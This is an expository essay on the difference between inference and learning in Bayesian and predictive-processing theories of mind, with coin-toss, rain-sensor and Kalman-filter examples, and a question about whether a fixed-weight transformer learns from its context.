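# Learning and inference in Bayesian and predictive-processing theories, and whether a fixed network learns from its context

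## What do Bayesian theories of mind mean by inference and by learning?

Bayesian theories of mind describe perceiving, reasoning and learning as operations on probabilities. A person who looks at a dim shape, or tries to work out what a new word means, starts with some expectations and revises them in light of inconclusive evidence. The framework began as an account of how people ought to reason, but, as Rescorla notes in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), cognitive scientists now use it to describe how the mind works. Colour vision shows why they find it attractive. The light that reaches the eye is the product of the surface's colour and the colour of the illumination. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, compare recovering the surface colour to solving y = a × b for a when only y is known. The answer cannot be deduced, but expectations about which surfaces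 and which lights are common can narrow it down.

The words "inference" and "learning" appear throughout this literature, but researchers use them in more than one way. The example of a single coin illustrates the problem.

### One coin, ten tosses

A box holds two coins, one that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it ten times. If all ten tosses are heads, Griffiths and colleagues calculate odds of about 357 to 1 that it is the 90% coin. If five are heads and five are tails, the odds are about 165 to 1 that it is the fair coin. Each coin becomes more or less likely depending on how probable it made the observed tosses.

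Now suppose a coin's bias θ, its probability of landing heads, could be anything between 0 and 1. Ten tosses give eight heads and two tails. What is the chance of heads on the next toss?

To answer, one needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. The hidden cause here is θ and the observations are the tosses. The model has two parts. The prior, P(θ), gives the probability of each possible bias before any toss, and the set of possibilities to which it gives some probability is the hypothesis space. The likelihood, P(data | θ), gives the probability of the tosses if the bias were θ, which for eight heads and two tails in a particular order is θ⁸(1−θ)². Bayes' rule combines the two:

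P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the data. The denominator, P(data), is the average of the likelihood over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the prior is the curve Beta(2,2). Its height is proportional to θ(1−θ), so it peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, which expresses a mild expectation that the coin is roughly fair. Multiplying θ(1−θ) by the likelihood gives θ⁹(1−θ)³, the shape of Beta(10,4). The update adds the number of heads to the prior's first number and the number of tails to its second. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical generalization* therefore treats the prior's two numbers as "virtual flips" that are added to the real ones.

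The mean of Beta(10,4) is 10/14, or about 0.714, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss. It lies between the prior mean of 0.5 and the 0.8 proportion of heads in the tosses. Statisticians call the distribution of future tosses, averaged over the posterior, the posterior predictive distribution. After a single toss that lands heads, the bias that fits the data best implies that the coin never lands tails, whereas averaging over the posterior from a Beta(2,2) prior gives a 3/5 probability of heads on the next toss. The posterior also shows how certain the estimate is. Precision, the inverse of variance, rises from 20 for the Beta(2,2) prior to about 74 for the Beta(10,4) posterior.

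Averaging over the possible biases also affects forecasts of more than one toss. The probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 0.524, slightly more than 0.714 squared (0.510), because a head on the first would be evidence of a higher bias. While the bias is unknown, the result of one toss changes the probability of heads on the next, even though the tosses would be independent if the bias were known.

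### Two names for one calculation

Goldwater's university lecture slides, *Cognitive Modeling*, introduce estimating a coin's probability of heads as a "simple inference task". The textbook chapter *Learning as conditional inference* uses almost the same problem as its first illustration of learning, and adds that statisticians call the problem parameter estimation when the coin's bias can take any value in a continuous range. Using the same arithmetic, a statistician may say that ten tosses support an inference about the bias, and a psychologist that an observer of the tosses has learned it.

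*Learning as conditional inference* defines learning as inference about something persistent, a hidden value that stays the same as observations arrive, so that every observation bears on it. In its example, a friend offers a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of being a trick coin, which would land heads 95% of the time. After five heads in a row, the probability that it is a trick coin is about 2%. The probability rises to 38% after ten heads and 94% after fifteen. Plotted against the number of tosses, these probabilities form a learning curve, and each point on it comes from applying Bayes' rule.

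In this usage, "inference" covers any computation of a posterior, including learning. Philosophers have argued over whether a process counts as inference when nobody is consciously reasoning. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, proposed that what people see is the conclusion of an unconscious inference from the stimulation of their senses, though he doubted that "conclusion" kept its ordinary meaning there. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that it does. He takes inference to be a reasoned change in view, which includes changes in degree of belief as well as the adoption or abandonment of whole beliefs. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's stricter account, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Kiefer replies that people draw conclusions they dislike in spite of themselves,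 and sometimes wake from a nap with a problem solved.

If Kiefer is right, an observer's revised estimate of the coin's bias is an inference in the full sense. It may also be learning, since the wide sense of "inference" doesn't exclude learning. To ask whether a change is learning or *only* inference, we need a narrower sense of "inference", and predictive processing is the clearest source for it.

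### Predictive processing and free energy

Predictive processing is a family of theories about how brains might carry out something like Bayesian updating. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, define it by a hierarchy of predictions, the reduction of prediction errors weighted by their precision, and the use of both to control action. Each layer of the hierarchy predicts the activity of the layer beneath it. The difference between the two, called the prediction error, passes upwards, and the higher layer revises its estimate so that its next prediction fits better. Low layers track fine detail, and high layers track stable things such as objects.

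An early simulation made the idea persuasive to neuroscientists. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to, but not when the bar extends well past it. This is odd if a cell only detects features inside its own patch. As Millidge, Seth and Buckley recount in *Predictive Coding* (2022), Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard reproduced the effect in 1999 with a small network in which higher units predict that bars continue. When a bar stops short, the prediction is wrong and the error unit fires. The simulation shows that the scheme can produce such cells, but it doesn't establish that the cortex works this way.

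The theory multiplies each error by its estimated precision, so that a glimpse in fog shifts an estimate less than a clear view does. The coin forecast also moves by only a fraction of each error, and the fraction shrinks as evidence accumulates. After the ten tosses the forecast is 0.714. If the eleventh toss lands heads, which counts as 1, the error is 0.286, and the forecast rises by a fifteenth of that, to 11/15 or 0.733. Heads on the first toss would have raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a fifth of the error of 0.5.

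There remains a practical obstacle. The denominator of Bayes' rule is an average over every hypothesis, which is a short calculation for a coin and an impossible one for a visual scene. Predictive processing borrows a way round it from physics and statistics. Take some approximate distribution, q, over the hidden causes. Its variational free energy is

F = −log P(data) + D(q, posterior)

where D measures how far q is from the true posterior. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The first term is the *surprise* of the data under the generative model. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and changing q so as to lower F brings q closer to the posterior. An equivalent formula for F uses only q and the generative model, so a system can lower F without first knowing the posterior.

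For the ten tosses the surprise is 6.17, in natural-logarithm units. An observer who ignored the tosses and kept Beta(2,2) as q would have a free energy of 8.33. Changing q to Beta(10,4) lowers the free energy to 6.17, and any other distribution would give a higher value. Wiese and Metzinger add that if q is a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, minimising free energy entails minimising precision-weighted prediction errors. The theory extends the same principle to movement, because an organism can also act to change the data it receives.

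### States, parameters and structure

In their review *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) describe the standard division, in which a brain infers the states, learns the parameters and selects the structure of its generative model.

A state is a hidden quantity that can differ from one observation to the next. If someone tosses the coin and covers it, the face that landed up is a state. Given the ten earlier tosses, the probability that it is heads is 0.714. If a friend who is right four times in five peeks and reports heads, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.909. A parameter, such as the coin's bias, is a hidden quantity that is constant in the model over a set of observations, so evidence about it accumulates.

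Structure concerns which variables the model contains and how they depend on one another. One model might treat the coin as fair and have no variable for bias, while another might include an unknown bias with a Beta(2,2) prior. Friston and Parr recommend choosing whichever model gives the data the higher probability. The ten tosses, in their particular order, have probability 0.00098 under the fair-coin model and 0.0021 under the other, which makes them a little over twice as probable if the bias is unknown. With the bias set at its best-fitting value, 0.8, they would be nearly seven times as probable as under the fair-coin model. The model with an unknown bias loses most of that advantage because the probability it gives the data is an average over all the biases it allows, including the many that fit badly. Griffiths and colleagues describe this penalty on flexible models as a Bayesian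 version of Occam's razor.

Bayes' rule applies to estimating the result of a covered coin toss, estimating the coin's bias and choosing between models, and in predictive processing all three reduce the same free energy. Inference and learning therefore differ in what they estimate, not in the mathematics of updating. In Friston and Parr's picture of the brain, the states that inference estimates change quickly, and the activity of neurons encodes them. The parameters that learning estimates change slowly, and the connections between neurons encode them. As long as these differences coincide, nobody has to decide which of them defines learning.

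### A network whose weights stay fixed

A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Training sets its weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. Its context is the input on which it conditions its next prediction, such as a question, a document or a series of examples.

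A network's predictions on the next case of a task often improve when its context contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, though whether it is learning is a separate question. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put flips of a biased coin into the context of several language models and tracked their forecasts. The initial forecasts were often skewed, and the flips influenced the forecasts more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did. With enough flips, the forecasts changed broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining deviation to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

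In an idealised example, a network's forecast of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.714 over the ten tosses, while its weights stay the same. If the context is cleared, the forecast returns to 0.5. Has the network learned the coin's bias, or has it only inferred it, using a procedure acquired in training (amortised inference)? The bias is a parameter, and in Friston and Parr's division, parameters are learned. But only the network's activations have changed, and in their account the brain holds its estimates of states in neural activity.

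Theorists have distinguished inference from learning in four ways. The first depends on what is being estimated, so that inference revises an estimate of a state and learning revises an estimate of a parameter. The second depends on timescale, with inference as the fast change that follows each observation and learning as the slow change that builds up over many. The third depends on where the change is stored. A system learns only if the evidence alters its connections, and a change confined to its activity is inference. The fourth depends on whether the system considers new hypotheses. Shifting probability among the hypotheses it already has is inference, and it learns only when it comes to consider a possibility to which its prior gave no probability.

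## Is inference about states and learning about parameters?

Of these four proposals, the division between states and parameters has the most developed mathematics. Statisticians used a similar division long before predictive processing existed, because they often had to estimate parameters from data whose causes they could not observe.

### Two coins of unknown bias

Suppose a box holds two coins, A and B, with unknown biases. Someone draws a coin at random, without knowing which it is, and gets eight heads in ten tosses. They return it to the box, draw again, and get three heads in ten tosses. They could estimate the biases by counting heads if they knew which coin produced each set of tosses. If they instead knew the biases, they could use Bayes' rule to work out which coin each set probably came from.

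The expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published in 1977, starts with a guess at the parameters and improves it. Suppose the guess is a bias of 0.6 for coin A and 0.5 for coin B. The expectation step, or E-step, keeps these biases fixed and calculates the probability of each hidden state. The probability that A produced the eight-head set is 0.73, and the probability that it produced the three-head set is 0.27. The maximisation step, or M-step, keeps these probabilities fixed and finds the biases that best fit the tosses. Assigning 73% of the eight-head set to A and 27% to B, and the reverse for the three-head set, gives biases of 0.667 for A and 0.433 for B. With these biases, the probability that A produced the eight-head set rises to 0.92, and the next M-step changes the biases to 0.759 and 0.342. After more rounds they settle close to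 0.80 and 0.30.

Both steps lower the same free energy, as Millidge and colleagues explain. The E-step changes q, the distribution over hidden states, and a better q can lower free energy only as far as the surprise of the data. The M-step changes the generative model, and a better model makes the data less surprising. The surprise of the twenty tosses is 13.6 under the initial guess, 13.1 after one M-step and about 12.5 once the biases settle.

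Inference finds the best explanation that the current model allows, while learning changes the model so that it allows better ones. Their results also differ in form, since the E-step produces a probability for every possible state, whereas the M-step produces a single best value for each bias, with no measure of its uncertainty.

### From statistics to the visual cortex

Rao and Ballard applied a similar division to vision in 1999, in the network that reproduced the cells that respond to the ends of bars. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, set out its equations. The network's generative model treats an image I as

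I = f(Ur) + noise

where r is a list of numbers for how strongly each hidden cause is present, U contains what each cause contributes to each pixel, and f is a fixed function. The activity of the neurons encodes r, and the strengths of the connections encode U. Perception is the estimation of r, and learning is the estimation of U.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses 6 and 2, and a single hidden cause. Under the current U, each unit of the cause adds 2 to the first pixel and 1 to the second. If we ignore the priors and let f leave its input unchanged, the best estimate of r is 2.8. That predicts brightnesses of 5.6 and 2.8, leaving errors of 0.4 and −0.8, and no value of r can remove both. The network then changes each connection by a small fraction of its remaining error multiplied by r. If the fraction is 0.01, the connections go from 2 and 1 to 2.011 and 0.978. One image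 hardly alters them, but if images with the same 3-to-1 ratio keep arriving, the connections move towards that ratio and the errors shrink.

The same errors drive the changes to r and U, and both changes lower a single objective, which includes a prior for each. The network also settles on a single best value for r, so its estimates of r and U have the same form, unlike those of the E-step and M-step. But it estimates r for each image and adjusts U across many images. The labels "state" and "parameter" were never strict. Jiang and Rao call both r and U parameters when they introduce the priors, and Rao (1999), in *An optimal estimation approach to visual perception and learning*, calls the hidden states of the world "hidden state parameters".

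Karl Friston later recast the network's objective as a variational free energy. Millidge and colleagues say the updates usually work best as a kind of expectation-maximisation, in which the estimates of the states nearly settle before the parameters change. Friston and Parr credit Rao and Ballard with the distinction between inference and learning, and think its importance may have been underappreciated. In *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, Friston and Frith (2015) derive both this distinction and the slower pace of learning directly from the difference between states and parameters.

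### The updates step by step

FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015) state the criterion most explicitly, in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*. They simulated an agent that sees one of two cues, chooses one of two actions and then either wins or doesn't. The agent starts with accurate beliefs about every step of the task except the last, so it has to learn the chances of winning. They were mainly interested in dopamine, and found that simulating its loss impaired the agent's performance but not its learning. However, their equations apply to any task with a limited number of states and outcomes.

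Let F₁ be the free energy at the first moment, F₂ the free energy at the second, and so on. The agent chooses its estimates as follows:

- estimate of the state at time t: the value that minimises Fₜ
- estimate of a parameter: the value that minimises F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₜ

Both estimates minimise the total. In this scheme, the current state affects only the current term, so the agent can ignore the other terms when estimating it, whereas a parameter affects every term. FitzGerald and colleagues say they treat states and parameters "identically" except that parameters do not vary over time, which allows information about them to accumulate.

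The agent's information about its parameters takes the form of counts. For every combination of a state and an outcome, it keeps a running total of how often they have occurred together. Since the state is hidden, the agent can't simply add 1 to the right total. When an outcome occurs, it adds the probability of each state to that state's total for the outcome:

new count = starting count + the sum, over every time the outcome occurred, of the probability of the state at that time

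Suppose an observer in a windowless room has a sensor outside that reads either wet or not wet. The sensor sometimes misses rain, and a sprinkler sometimes sets it off on a dry day. The weather is the state, and the sensor's chances of reading wet in rain and on dry days are the parameters. Rain and dry weather each have a prior probability of 0.5. The observer's counts for rainy days are 8 wet readings and 2 not wet, which gives an average chance of 0.8 that the sensor reads wet in rain. The counts for dry days are 1 wet and 9 not wet, which gives an average chance of 0.1.

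Now the sensor reads wet. Bayes' rule gives

P(rain | wet) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.889

The observer then adds 0.889 to the wet count for rain and 0.111 to the wet count for dry weather.

| Weather | Wet count | Not-wet count | Average chance of a wet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 8 → 8.889 | 2 → 2 | 0.800 → 0.816 |
| Dry | 1 → 1.111 | 9 → 9 | 0.100 → 0.110 |

This calculation uses the average likelihood, which is exact for a single reading. FitzGerald and colleagues use the average of the log likelihood, which they calculate with the digamma function. With their form and the same starting counts, the probability of rain would be 0.930 on a first pass.

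If each day's weather is independent of the previous day's, the probability of rain returns to 0.5 the following morning, but the new counts remain. If the sensor reads wet again, the probability of rain rises to 0.881, slightly lower than after the first wet reading. The first reading raised the estimated chance of a wet reading by about a tenth for dry days but only a fiftieth for rainy days, so a wet reading is now slightly weaker evidence of rain.

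The size of the counts determines how far a new observation can move an estimate, and the equations contain no separate learning rate. If the observer had started with counts of 80 and 20 for rain and 10 and 90 for dry weather, the same wet reading would have moved the 0.8 estimate only to 0.802.

In this example, the criterion clearly separates inference from learning. The observer infers that it is probably raining and learns a little about the sensor. Only the estimate of the sensor's reliability is still useful the next day.

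### A parameter is one more hidden variable

If states and parameters differ only in whether they vary, a parameter looks like another hidden variable, and estimating it like another inference. Friston's own work encourages this reading. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) group hidden states, decisions, parameters and hyperparameters (which here set prior probabilities for states and decisions) together as external states. The same rule updates the estimate of each one, moving it in the direction that lowers free energy.

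Treating parameters this way removes one of the contrasts in the two-coin example, where only the M-step could make the data less surprising. In a fully Bayesian treatment, parameters have a prior and a posterior, and the surprise of the data depends on an average over all possible parameter values, which doesn't change when the observer's estimate does. In the earlier example of one coin and ten tosses, the observer's free energy fell, but the surprise of the tosses stayed the same. The observer had learned the coin's bias by improving q under an unchanged model, as an E-step does.

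A fully Bayesian treatment also needs a probability distribution for every parameter, not just a best value. Friston and Parr criticise machine-learning versions of predictive coding for omitting these distributions. They argue that a network can't properly calculate how free energy changes without a measure of uncertainty about the weights.

The remaining claim is that evidence accumulates for parameters and not for states. The rain sensor shows that this, too, depends partly on an approximation. After the first wet reading, either it rained, with probability 0.889, and the whole reading belongs to the wet count for rain, or it was dry, with probability 0.111, and the whole reading belongs to the wet count for dry weather. The exact posterior keeps these as alternatives. To make the calculation manageable, FitzGerald and colleagues assume that the posteriors for the state and the parameters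 are independent, and so add a fraction of the reading to each count. The average chance of a wet reading in rain is 0.816 either way, but the approximation loses the connection between what the weather was and how reliable the sensor is.

Because of that connection, later evidence can change the estimate of an earlier state. Suppose the sensor reads wet again on the second day, and this time the observer goes outside and finds that it's dry. The sensor now seems more prone to false alarms, so the first day's reading was weaker evidence than it appeared. Exact Bayesian updating lowers the probability that it rained on the first day from 0.889 to 0.815. The 2015 scheme doesn't revise its earlier estimate, though FitzGerald and colleagues note that a learner could also work offline, on information gathered over a longer period.

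States can also persist. The full version of their equation carries forward the previous state estimate, adjusted for the probability that the state has changed. If there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, the second day starts with a probability of rain of 0.733 instead of 0.5, and another wet reading raises it to 0.953. The more persistent the weather is, the more useful the old evidence remains. If the weather never changed, every reading would be evidence about the same hidden quantity, and the weather would meet the definition of a parameter. A parameter that drifts, such as the bias of a coin that slowly wears down, is between a state and a parameter.

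### Coins from a mint

Like persistence, the choice of observations can blur the line between states and parameters, because a quantity can be constant over one set and vary over a larger set that contains it.

Suppose a mint is either precise or erratic, each with a prior probability of 0.5. If it is precise, all its coins are fair. If it is erratic, half its coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Someone takes three coins and tosses each three times. The first coin gives three heads, the second three tails and the third three heads. The probability of each of these runs is 0.125 if the mint is precise and 0.365 if it is erratic. Together, the three runs raise the probability that the mint is erratic from 0.5 to 0.96.

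Now a fourth coin lands heads on its first toss. For someone who has never seen a coin from this mint, the chance that it will land heads again is 0.66. For the person who has tossed the other three, it is 0.81, because they have good reason to think that the mint's coins are strongly biased one way or the other. They have learned from the earlier coins how much to conclude from a single toss.

This depends on knowing which tosses came from the same coin. If the nine tosses had come from nine different coins, the probability of an erratic mint would have stayed at 0.5, because a single toss of a random coin has the same chance of landing heads whichever kind of mint made the coin.

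A coin's bias is a parameter for someone tossing that one coin, but for someone studying the mint, the bias is a hidden quantity that differs from coin to coin, while the type of mint stays the same.

| Hidden quantity | Stays the same over | Can differ between |
|---|---|---|
| Face of a covered coin | one toss | tosses |
| Bias of a coin | all tosses of that coin | coins from one mint |
| Type of mint | all coins from that mint | mints |

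Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, meaning a generative model in which the parameters at one level come from a distribution at the level above. In the earlier example of a single coin, the prior Beta(2,2) was given. A hierarchical model can treat the prior's two numbers as unknown and estimate them from other coins. More levels can be added above this, such as one for a country with many mints.

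Hierarchical models became important in cognitive science because they offered an account of where prior expectations come from. Any evidence is compatible with countless generalisations, so people need constraints on which ones they consider. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, call these constraints overhypotheses. They accept that some must be innate, but argue that hierarchical models can explain how people acquire the rest. Kemp's doctoral thesis, *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2007), describes how representations at the upper levels of such a model provide the constraints.

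One of Kemp and colleagues' examples is the shape bias in word learning, the tendency to extend a new word to things of the same shape. Each word is like a coin from the mint, and the objects it names are like tosses of that coin. Balls have roughly the same shape but come in many colours, and so do spoons. A child who has learned a few such words has evidence that the objects a word names generally tend to share a shape but not a colour. The child can then hear a new word for a single unfamiliar object and apply it to others of that shape. Kemp and colleagues also modelled how a learner might group categories into broader kinds, such as objects and substances. The distinction matters because shape is a poor guide to naming substances such as sand.

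Their models acquired overhypotheses of both kinds. That supports the claim that experience could supply such constraints, though it doesn't establish that children get them in this way. An ordinary word meaning, such as the typical shape of a spoon, is constant across the objects the word names but varies from word to word. Psychologists say that a child learns both what spoons look like and the shape bias. But if varying at some level of the hierarchy were enough to make a quantity a state, the child would learn only the shape bias and would infer what spoons look like.

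### Relative to which model?

A defender of the criterion can accept all of this and reply that "state" and "parameter" were always meant to name roles rather than kinds of thing. The difference between mothers and daughters is real even though the same woman can be a mother to one person and a daughter to another. A quantity is a parameter relative to a model and a set of observations if the model has one value of it for the whole set, and a state if the model has a separate value for each observation. A coin's bias can therefore, without contradiction, be a parameter relative to the tosses of that coin and a state relative to the mint's output.

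The best reason for keeping the roles of state and parameter separate is that they make a practical difference. For example, two people might watch the same ten tosses, eight of which land heads. The first believes that all the tosses use a single coin, with a Beta(2,2) prior on its bias. The second believes that the mint supplies a new coin for every toss, and already knows that the coins' biases follow Beta(2,2). The first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.714, and the second puts it at 0.5. The second person also updates after every toss, raising the estimated bias of the coin just tossed to 0.6 after heads or lowering it to 0.4 after tails, but those estimates don't help predict the next coin's bias. Both people apply the same rule to the same data, but their forecasts differ because bias is a parameter in the first model and a state in the second.

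Friston and Frith's simulation of birdsong has the same relative structure. They generated songs with two Lorenz attractors, which are sets of equations whose solutions can vary chaotically. The fast attractor controls the pitch and loudness of individual chirps. The other is about ten times slower, and one of its states serves as what Friston and Frith call a control parameter for the fast attractor, which can fall still, repeat itself or become chaotic as that state changes. A constant, θ, sets the strength of this influence. A simulated listening bird infers the states of both attractors as the song unfolds. When two birds start with different models and sing to each other, perceptual learning makes their models converge. So the slow state acts as a parameter for the chirps, but Friston and Frith count the bird's estimate of it as inference because the state varies over the song.

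Their choice is reasonable, but it depends on taking the song as the relevant set of observations. A simulation has a stated model and a definite beginning and end. Outside simulations, somebody has to decide what the set is, and that decision can change whether an update counts as inference or learning. Suppose an observer tosses one coin ten times and raises the estimated chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.714. If those tosses are the whole set, the observer has learned a parameter. If the observer later tosses a second coin from the same mint and we describe all the tosses together, the first coin's bias becomes one of the quantities that vary. By the criterion, the original update was then inference about a state, even though the ten tosses and the observer's response to them are the same.

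The main drawback of making the distinction relative to a model is that we can no longer determine from the change itself whether somebody learned. We can say only that they learned relative to one model and inferred relative to another. This is harmless for a statistician, who wrote the model down. With a brain or a neural network, we first have to find out which model, if any, it uses.

Forecasts alone may not reveal whether a forecaster represents a parameter. For example, an urn might start with two balls marked heads and two marked tails. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, then returns it along with another ball of the same kind. The sequences of draws have the same probabilities as the tosses of a coin with a Beta(2,2) prior on its bias. After eight heads and two tails, the urn holds ten heads balls out of fourteen, so the chance of drawing heads is 0.714, the same as for the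 coin. The description of the urn contains no fixed, hidden bias, yet a forecaster who kept a tally of the balls would make the same predictions as one who estimated the bias of a coin.

The roles also leave out the persistence that many people expect of learning. An observer who estimates a coin's bias and forgets it a minute later has still estimated a parameter. The criterion requires the coin's bias to stay the same over the tosses, but it does not require the observer's estimate to last for any particular time.

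A fixed network that reads examples of a task is in much the same position as the person tossing coins from the mint. The task is constant within a context but varies between contexts, so it is a parameter relative to the examples in one context and a state relative to the full set of contexts. The criterion therefore classifies the same improvement in the network's predictions as learning if we consider one context, and as inference if we consider the full set.

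## Is learning just slower inference?

Sorting changes by speed seems to avoid the main drawback of sorting them by role, which is that we have to know which model the system uses to tell a state from a parameter. We can time a change in a brain or a network without knowing anything about its model. Sorting by speed also fits everyday experience, since people recognise a face in under a second but take years to learn a language.

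### Fast and slow in active inference

Active inference extends predictive processing to planning and action. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out its mathematics for tasks with a limited number of states and outcomes. The agent estimates states during a trial, while slower changes in its synapses encode what it learns about how states produce outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues find the slower pace reasonable because this learning needs evidence from many pairings of states and outcomes.

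Their learning rule uses the same kind of counts as the rain sensor example, but written as a rate:

rate of change of a count = starting count + evidence so far − current count

After one wet reading, the right-hand side is zero when the sensor's count for rain is 8.889, so the count moves from 8 towards that value, quickly at first and then more slowly. Because synapses change much more slowly than perception, Da Costa and colleagues find that simulations take less computation if each count moves to its final value in one step at the end of the trial. The agent ends up with the same posterior either way, so the slowness is a hypothesis about synapses that the mathematics of updating doesn't require. With the one-step update, however, the agent can't use what it learns about the sensor early in a trial to interpret later readings in the same trial.

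In their account, learning a model's structure is also slower than perception, but they don't say it is slower than learning parameters. One method they describe, Bayesian model reduction, checks whether a simpler version of the model would have given the data a higher probability. In simulations of abstract rule learning, researchers ran this check at the end of every trial, which is also when the counts change.

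Some inference is slow as well. A detective might need months to infer who committed a single burglary. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015), Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston propose that higher levels of the brain's hierarchy predict events over longer periods. A meal raises blood glucose minutes or hours later, so an animal has to predict that far ahead to eat before it runs short. Blood glucose is a state, however slowly it changes, and so was the slow variable in the birdsong simulation. Learning can also be very quick, as when one bad oyster puts a person off oysters for years.

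### From accumulating to tracking

A defender of the timescale criterion could reply that it concerns whether the system treats the hidden quantity as changing or fixed, not how long a task takes. Generalised filtering, a family of methods that estimate states, parameters and noise levels together from a stream of data, makes this idea precise. In one version, parameters have equations of motion, as states do, and differ from states only in having a prior expectation that they hardly move. Evidence changes the velocity of a parameter's estimate, and a damping term resists that velocity, so a brief fluctuation in the data has little effect. The damping is stronger when the prior expectation is held with more confidence.

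That expectation can be stronger or weaker. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, shows the effect in the simplest case. Suppose a hidden quantity changes between observations by a random step with mean zero and variance q. Each observation equals the hidden quantity plus noise with variance 1. The observer's estimate has variance P.

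1. The quantity may have moved since the last observation, so the variance of the estimate grows to P + q.
2. A new observation arrives, and the estimate moves by a fraction K of the prediction error, where K = (P + q) / (P + q + 1).
3. The variance of the estimate falls to (P + q)(1 − K), which works out to be equal to K.

The fraction K is called the gain. Because the variance after each observation equals the gain, we can calculate each gain from the one before:

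new K = (K + q) / (K + q + 1)

The gain stops changing when the new K equals the old one. That happens when K² + qK − q = 0, which gives

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

For q = 0.01 the gain settles at about 0.095, and for q = 1 at about 0.618. For q = 0 it keeps falling toward zero, and if the observer starts with a flat prior, it is 1 at the first observation, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and 0.01 at the hundredth.

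| Observation | Gain if q = 0 | Gain if q = 0.01 | Gain if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.667 |
| 4th | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.619 |
| 10th | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.618 |
| 100th | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.618 |

With q = 0 and a flat prior, the estimate is an equally weighted average of all the observations. With q = 0.01, once the gain has settled, the weight of an old observation halves about every seven observations. With q = 1, each new observation cuts the weight of the earlier ones to 38% of what it was. The same equation covers these cases and every value of q in between, though it seems natural to say that the observer with q = 0 learns a constant and the observer with q = 1 tracks a state.

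There is one sharp break, at q = 0, because evidence can accumulate without limit only about a quantity that never changes. Separating learning from inference there would be exact but not very useful. Languages change, sensors wear out and friends change their tastes, so most of what people are said to learn would count as inference. It would also be hard to tell whether q was zero or just small, since over the first four observations the gain for q = 0.01 stays within 0.01 of the gain for q = 0.

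The gain depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise, so it doesn't measure how fast the hidden quantity moves. If the noise variance fell from 1 to 0.01, an observer of the quantity with q = 0.01 would have a gain of 0.618. The gain would also be 0.618 if the noise variance stayed at 1 but the observer looked only once every hundred steps, because the drift between looks would then have a variance of 1. A slowly drifting quantity can therefore produce slow or rapid updates, depending on how clearly and how often someone observes it.

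### When the rates are far apart

I think the best way to defend the timescale criterion is to accept that there is a continuum but argue that real systems are not spread evenly along it. If some variables in a system change very fast and the rest change very slowly, the fast ones settle while the slow ones have barely moved.

In the two-pixel example from the discussion of Rao and Ballard's network, adjusting the connections raised the best estimate of the hidden cause for the same image only from 2.8 to 2.804. The change is so small that, in practice, the connections can be treated as constants while the network infers the cause. If the adjustment had been fifty times as large, the connections would have changed from 2 and 1 to 2.56 and −0.12, and the best estimate would have dropped to 2.30, making the first estimate out of date.

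Bazargani, Urbas and colleagues (2026), in *Online Generalised Predictive Coding*, support the division with the physicist Hermann Haken's slaving principle. It holds that when a system with many interacting parts is close to a sudden change in its overall behaviour, a few slow variables come to constrain many fast ones. Bazargani and colleagues liken the fast variables to the activity of neurons and the slow ones to changes in synapses and in the chemical signals that regulate them. If brains work this way, the division between fast and slow is a physical fact about them, whichever model we use to describe them. But the paper's simulations assume the separation, so they can't show that brains have it.

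The algorithm processes each observation only once, as it arrives. It updates its state estimates at every observation but revises its parameters only once every 64, 128, 256 or 512 observations. In the simulations it received 10,000 observations of three interacting species, so it revised its parameters about 20 to 160 times. The parameter estimates settled, and the algorithm could track the species even when its model had the wrong form of equations, as long as the model represented their motion in enough detail. These results come from single runs, without repeats from different random starting points.

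The algorithm shows that a system can infer and learn at the same time if it does so at different rates, but it gives less support to defining learning by its speed. Its estimates of precision change on the same slow schedule as its parameters, and Bazargani and colleagues compare those estimates to attention, so a definition based only on speed would count a shift of attention as learning. Infrequent updates also need not accumulate information over many observations. Bazargani and colleagues describe each slow update as combining information from a whole window of observations, but the smoothing settings in their published algorithm would give the latest observation at least 80% of the weight.

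Even the gap between the two rates is partly a modelling choice. Bazargani and colleagues describe the interval between slow updates as an implicit belief about how fast the parameters change. They choose it the same way they choose their other settings, by picking the version with the lowest free energy over the whole run. They plan to replace slowly changing parameters with hidden states at higher levels of a hierarchy, which would preserve the gap in speed.

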